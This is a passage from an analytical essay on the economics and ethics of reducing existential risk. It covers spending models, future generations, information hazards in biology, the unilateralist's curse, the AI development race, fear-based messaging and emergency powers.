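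Jones's most cautious recommendation is to spend at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. That is about 170 times what private donors give to AI safety. Jones assumes that the money would go straight into useful work, but there are far too few trained researchers to spend it well, so a gradual increase would be easier to defend.

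### What a tenfold error would do

Each of these inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The last column shows the result if either the baseline risk or the effect of spending is ten times smaller than assumed. In the first four rows, the measures still remove the same proportion of the baseline risk when that risk is smaller.

| Calculation | Original result | Result if one input is ten times smaller |
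|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious inputs | $646 billion benefit for $400 billion | $65 billion, so it fails |
| Shulman and Thornley, more realistic inputs | $8 trillion benefit for $400 billion | $805 billion, so it passes |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey estimate, 5% discounting | $1,300–$52,000 per life-year | $13,000–$520,000, so it may pass or fail |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, all estimates, future generations counted fully | $0.13–$1,600 per life-year | $1.25–$16,000, so it passes |
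| Jones, baseline | 15.8% of GDP a year | Zero |

Jones's result is the most sensitive to its assumptions. If spending is only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend falls to zero. The 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, spread evenly over the years to 2100, come to about 0.05% per decade for superforecasters and 0.4% for specialists. In Jones's model, the best amount is zero with the superforecasters' forecast and about 5% of GDP with the specialists'. A government using the model therefore has to decide whose forecasts to believe.

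The drop to zero is sudden partly because the model has no unusually good first projects, so if the average project isn't worth funding, none is. In reality, a few cheap measures, such as letting outsiders test a dangerous AI model, could be worth paying for even if the risk is low.

People know even less about what the money would achieve. In Jones's baseline, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years ($3.1 trillion) removes about 3% of the risk from AI. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to remove at least 5% of the combined risk from three threats, which makes each dollar about 12 times as effective. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. Research to narrow this range might be more useful than another estimate of the danger.

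### Do future generations count?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it matters morally that extinction would prevent later generations from existing. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, sets out the two main positions. On the total view, the total amount of well-being is what matters, so preventing trillions of good lives is an immense loss. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and people who never exist do not miss out on anything.

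Leigh finds it hard to believe that extra lives worth living have no value. He also objects to discounting future lives as economists discount income. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today would count as much as about 39 billion lives in 500 years. But the total view has awkward consequences too. It could require people now alive to accept severe hardship for a tiny reduction in extinction risk.

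Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments could not keep such a policy and don't need to. The most promising work on AI and pandemics already passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, so they expect governments that apply this test to achieve nearly all of the available reduction in existential risk. Their conclusion depends on returns falling steeply once governments have funded the best measures, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

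The case for much higher government spending does not depend on counting benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test on the benefits to living Americans alone, and Jones's baseline also counts only living Americans. Including one future generation the size of today's population would raise Jones's spending figure from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Refuges are harder to justify if we don't count future generations, because they would save only a small fraction of the people alive in a catastrophe. Governments could still pay for them if voters cared enough about humanity's survival. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 each per year, that would provide $1.65 billion. Preventing nuclear war also ranks much higher for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century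 at 5% but the existential risk from one at only 0.1%.

Existential risk work must be more cost-effective to justify a private donor's money than a rich government's, because donors can save lives very cheaply elsewhere. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, estimates that immediate extinction would deprive people now alive of 247 billion years of life. Lowering that risk by 0.01 percentage points therefore saves about 25 million life-years. This is worth $2.5 trillion at the $100,000 that rich countries will pay for a year of healthy life. But good global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100, and at that rate the same reduction is worth only $2.5 billion, close to the bottom of AI Impacts' range. A donor who cares only about living people should therefore fund existential risk work only if it is exceptionally cheap for what it achieves.

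### Personal, institutional and policy levers

Nobody seems to have measured the three kinds of lever against one another, so these ratings are rough judgements:

| Lever | Effect if successful | Chance of success | Time needed | Strength of evidence | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal: household habits and supplies | Tiny for the world, useful for the household | High | Days to years | Good | Almost anyone |
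| Personal: votes and letters | Potentially large | Very low for one person | Hours | A few good experiments on legislators | Citizens of democracies |
| Personal: jobs and donations | Small to large | Depends heavily on fit and on the organisation | Minutes to decades | Weak | People with marketable skills or spare money |
| Institutional: safety rules, grants, insurance conditions | Moderate, sometimes large | Moderate if managers are willing | Months to years | Mixed | Managers, staff, funders, insurers |
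| Policy: laws, treaties, public spending | Largest | Low for any one proposal | Years to decades | Good for some policies, very weak for one contributor's share | Officials, legislators, organised campaigns |

Laws and treaties can have the largest effect because a law binds companies that wouldn't act voluntarily, and a treaty can stop countries from leaving the cost to others. But they are hard to get adopted. Participants in the nuclear survey gave its six measures median chances of adoption of only 5–30%, even with a campaign budget of $500 million.

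It is also nearly impossible to measure what any one person contributed to passing a law, even if the contribution is real. Suppose 1,000 people contribute equally and together raise a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 20%. Each adds 0.01 percentage points. To detect a change that small, a researcher would need to compare about 140 million campaigns that had one such person's help with as many that didn't.

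Someone with little influence can still do worthwhile work on policy. If a state bill would save 100 lives on average, and one message in 17,000 changes the result, each message saves about 0.006 lives. That is as good as giving about $30 to a charity that saves a life for $5,000. If it takes 130,000 messages to change the result, each is equivalent to giving about $4. Either value can justify a few minutes' work, but not giving up a career.

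Before joining a group, people who want to do more can check whether it is making progress, such as whether legislators have adopted its amendments or officials have asked for its advice. They may also have more influence at work than over a national law. A laboratory manager who buys DNA only from suppliers that screen orders can see the change within weeks. In countries where political campaigning is dangerous, an employer or professional body may be the only safe place to start.

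### Spreading or concentrating effort

A small donor who wants to do the most good should usually give everything to the best opportunity, while a large funder should spread its money. Suppose that each doubling of funding produces three units of benefit for problem A and one for problem B. A already receives $600 million a year and B receives $100 million. An extra $1,000 does twice as much good for B, because it raises B's funding by a proportion six times larger, while each doubling is worth a third as much. B remains the better choice until its funding reaches $200 million, when extra money does equal good for either problem. A funder with $500 million should therefore give the first $100 million to B and then split the rest, with $300 million for A and $100 million for B.

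Shulman and Thornley point out that measures against the same threat can also make one another less valuable, because each leaves less risk for the next to remove. A funder who adds up separate estimates will therefore overestimate their combined benefit. Having several measures is still useful in case one of them doesn't work at all.

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason for a small donor to split a gift, since giving half to an option that looks worse lowers the expected benefit. A large funder has more to gain from trying several approaches, because it can learn which ones work and move its money to those later. It can also fund work that would be valuable under different assumptions about the risk or future generations.

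People usually achieve more in skilled work by specialising. Someone who spends ten years on verifying arms treaties can do things that ten people who each spend a year on it can't. The field can still cover all four threats if different people specialise in different ones.

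## When does an attempt to reduce risk make it worse?

Some projects meant to reduce existential risk increase it, but cost-effectiveness estimates usually assume that the worst a project can do is waste money. A programme to reflect sunlight could increase the risk if it stopped suddenly, and a bunker could do so if it made a leader bolder. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and a 10% chance of raising it by 0.05 points. The expected benefit is 0.006 points and the expected harm is 0.005 points, so the chance of backfiring cancels five-sixths of the project's value.

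### Information hazards

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, often because it helps people do harm. A warning about a threat can itself be an information hazard. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recount that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. In a 1999 message that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. As far as anyone knows, the programme never produced a usable weapon.

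Research can help attackers more directly. In 2001 Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice reported that they had altered the mousepox virus so that it killed vaccinated mice. A similar change might make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. People who defended publishing the result argued that if it had been kept secret, another laboratory might have made the same mistake with a virus that infects people. Some experts also credit the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

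Secrecy can backfire too. In 2013 the discoverers of what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no known antitoxin worked against it. The secrecy also kept most other laboratories from looking for a treatment. When some of them eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

A result is hard to hide once people know it exists. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference how his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. American government advisers then recommended against publishing the work, but the dispute drew attention to the experiment, and the work appeared in 2012 anyway.

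Lewis and colleagues therefore want scientists to assess the danger before an experiment starts. They also suggest releasing results in whatever way most favours defenders over attackers. By that standard, the botulinum sequence should probably have been shared more widely, because the worst case was a limited terrorist attack. Vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so the mousepox researchers needed a much stronger reason to publish.

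The researchers who found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past DNA screening software handled disclosure well. They first worked in confidence with a maker of the software to find a fix, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. They also withheld some data and asked a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to decide who should have access to it, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

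*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) warns against publishing a weakness in biosecurity software before there is a fix, setting an impossible deadline, demanding a reward, testing the weakness without the owner's consent, or making something dangerous to prove the point. Computer security researchers often set deadlines, and one US agency may publish a flaw after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. Such deadlines put useful pressure on software companies, but a biological weakness may have no fix.

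### The unilateralist's curse

A scientist who keeps a dangerous result secret can't stop somebody else from publishing it. Suppose five groups could each carry out a harmful act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general formula:

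P(somebody acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is each group's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of groups. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The result depends on the groups judging independently. If all five relied on the same evidence and always made the same mistakes, the chance of a mistake would be only 10%.

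The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If five states can each block a good resolution, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, they will block it 41% of the time.

For example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, and in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did, expecting a few rabbits to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

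In 2016 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, built the horsepox virus from about $100,000 of made-to-order DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, so critics feared that his method would help someone recreate smallpox. NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) found that an American government laboratory had a natural sample he could have studied. Evans worried that restrictions on the sample might stop the company funding him from selling a vaccine.

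He also belonged to the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research, but the committee heard about the work only after he had completed it (Inglesby, 2018, *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*). A couple of journals rejected the paper, and at least one mentioned security. *PLOS One* published it after an internal committee approved it without consulting outside security experts. Because an author needs only one willing journal, Inglesby wants the main review to happen before an experiment starts or receives funding.

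Experts disagree about how much the paper would help an attacker. The chair of the journal's committee told NPR that the technical advance was fairly minor, while the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* (DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall) concluded that such work would remain difficult even after publication. Horsepox is an imperfect example of the curse, because the model assumes that everyone is acting for the common good, and here a company hoped to profit. The project may also have made similar work seem normal. Hardly anyone reacted when the same company announced a second synthetic poxvirus in January 2020, according to *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020).

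### Deferring to the group, and what it costs

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups could share their evidence, obey an existing law or institution, or take a vote. If the five groups in the example acted only when a majority agreed, the chance of a harmful act would fall from 41% to just under 1%. They also suggest that a group that can't consult the others could imagine how they would vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model with four agents, each should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

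Deferring to the majority also prevents good acts that most people misjudge. Suppose an act is beneficial, but each of five groups has only a 40% chance of recognising this. At least one would act 92% of the time if they decided separately, but a majority would approve only 32% of the time. In 1971, for example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, but many people are now glad he did.

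*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, also cites Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov. It argues that people who break ranks already face punishment, lost funding and pressure from friends, so another rule favouring conformity would do more harm than good. But successful rebels are easier to remember than failed ones, and few of them could have caused a global disaster by being wrong.

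One reader of the post proposed a sensible compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People should form their own views and argue for them, but defer to others before doing something dangerous and irreversible. The case for deference is weaker when the others have something to hide, as some of Ellsberg's colleagues did.

### Safety-minded companies and the AI race

Fear of a rival can lead cautious people to build the thing they are afraid of. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an immensely powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany might be working on one, so he helped to start Britain's bomb project. Germany never came close to building a bomb. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the next year the United States used the bomb on Japan.

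Critics see a similar pattern in AI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who thought advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two men launched OpenAI with others that December. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, intending it to be more careful than OpenAI.

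When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had a similar chatbot that it had kept from general release, partly out of caution. Google announced a public product about ten weeks later. This is good evidence that OpenAI's release made Google move faster, but it doesn't show how much sooner the most dangerous systems will arrive as a result.

The founders reply that other people would have built advanced AI anyway, so it is better to have careful developers among the leaders. Anthropic adds that safety researchers need the most capable models to study, and that a leading company can raise standards elsewhere. Some evidence supports this last claim. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months. Anthropic also says it held back its first chatbot in 2022 to avoid speeding up the race, although it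 released a chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

A careful new AI company can still increase the overall risk by adding competition. Suppose it has a 30% chance of being the first to build a dangerous system, and its care would halve the risk in that case. If nothing else changed, founding it would cut the overall risk by 15%. But if the extra competition made every developer's system more than about 18% riskier, the company would do more harm than good. Nobody has measured how much such a company's care would reduce the risk or how much the extra competition would increase it.

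*Democratising Risk* challenges the premise that somebody was bound to build the technology. Cremer and Kemp point to a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed further research. The precedent is encouraging, but weather weapons had shown little military value, so governments gave up much less than they would by renouncing advanced AI.

Companies can limit the danger by deciding in advance when they would no longer have a reason to race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify. The promise would be more convincing if outsiders could check and enforce it.

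### Alarming messages

The email experiment in which frightening messages about climate change reduced petition signatures is not typical. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles covering more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages modestly changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and worked better when they included advice on what to do. The researchers found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. But many of these studies were about health risks that people can reduce themselves, whereas individuals can rarely reduce the risk of nuclear war on their own.

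In a 2024 study, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 approaches to communicating about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information increased people's willingness to share a message on social media the most. But none of the approaches made people work harder at a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced their effort. Organisers who judge a campaign only by shares could therefore miss that it had failed to increase action, or had reduced it.

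How a message ends may matter too. In a small experiment published in 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave students articles about global warming that ended with either disaster or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical about warming after reading the disastrous ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. Campaigners can guard against such surprises by testing a message on a small group first and measuring what people do.

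### Response risk and concentrated power

Cremer and Kemp use "response risk" for the danger that a measure against a catastrophe will do great harm. The threat of extinction can seem to justify almost anything, so a government might use it to take emergency powers and then keep them. Cremer and Kemp argue that fear of sudden nuclear attack helped give American presidents sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died under governments that used more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. That may be partly because governments that rely on such powers are worse at disaster relief.

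Another of their examples, the Patriot Act, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and greatly expanded surveillance. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but later made 14 permanent and extended the other two. Edward Snowden then revealed that the government was using one of the extended provisions to collect phone records in bulk. An independent board reviewed the programme and reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The provision's expiry date had achieved little until outsiders could examine the evidence, but Congress ended the bulk collection the year after the board's report.

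Cremer and Kemp think the study of existential risk is especially open to misuse because of its "techno-utopian approach", their term for combining the beliefs that people should become more than human, that more happy lives are always better, and that the far future matters most. They criticise a 2019 paper in which Nick Bostrom considers worldwide surveillance, with everyone made to wear cameras and microphones. He proposed it only if somebody invents a technology that lets almost anyone devastate civilisation. Cremer and Kemp say that aspiring autocrats could easily exploit such ideas, and that the governments and companies most able to run the surveillance often also build the dangerous technologies.

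They want ordinary citizens to deliberate on proposals before governments adopt them. They argue that people who would bear a risk should help decide whether to take it, and that diverse groups make fewer mistakes. The second claim relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem does not support such conclusions about real groups.

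Some people who work on existential risk reply that they have never held the beliefs being criticised. Others doubt that donors would let people with different values make their decisions. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for prevention does not depend on any of the three beliefs, because it counts only benefits that governments already recognise. Voters can also be short-sighted, as their preference for disaster relief over preparedness suggests, and future generations cannot vote.

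These replies weaken the description of the field more than they weaken the warning about power. Democratic approval is most important for measures that would restrict everyone, such as surveillance or emergency rule. A foundation choosing between two studies of nuclear winter needs expert critics more than it needs a citizens' assembly.

### Checks before acting

1. Ask whether publicity would help attackers more than defenders. Al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons because of its enemies' warnings.
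2. Before keeping something secret, ask who needs it to find a remedy. Withholding the botulinum sequence delayed the discovery that an existing antitoxin worked.
3. Look for a safer way to get the same benefit, and consult people with no stake in the project before starting. Evans could have pursued the natural horsepox sample, and the WHO committee learned of his work too late to suggest it.
4. Find out why others who could have acted chose not to. Austin was far from the only Australian who could have imported rabbits.
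5. Write down what would be a reason to stop. Rotblat left the bomb project when the German threat faded, but most of his colleagues carried on.
6. Test whether a message changes what people do. The gloomy climate messages spread well but did not get more trees planted.
7. Give any emergency power an end date and an independent reviewer who can see the evidence. The phone records programme survived the first but not the second.
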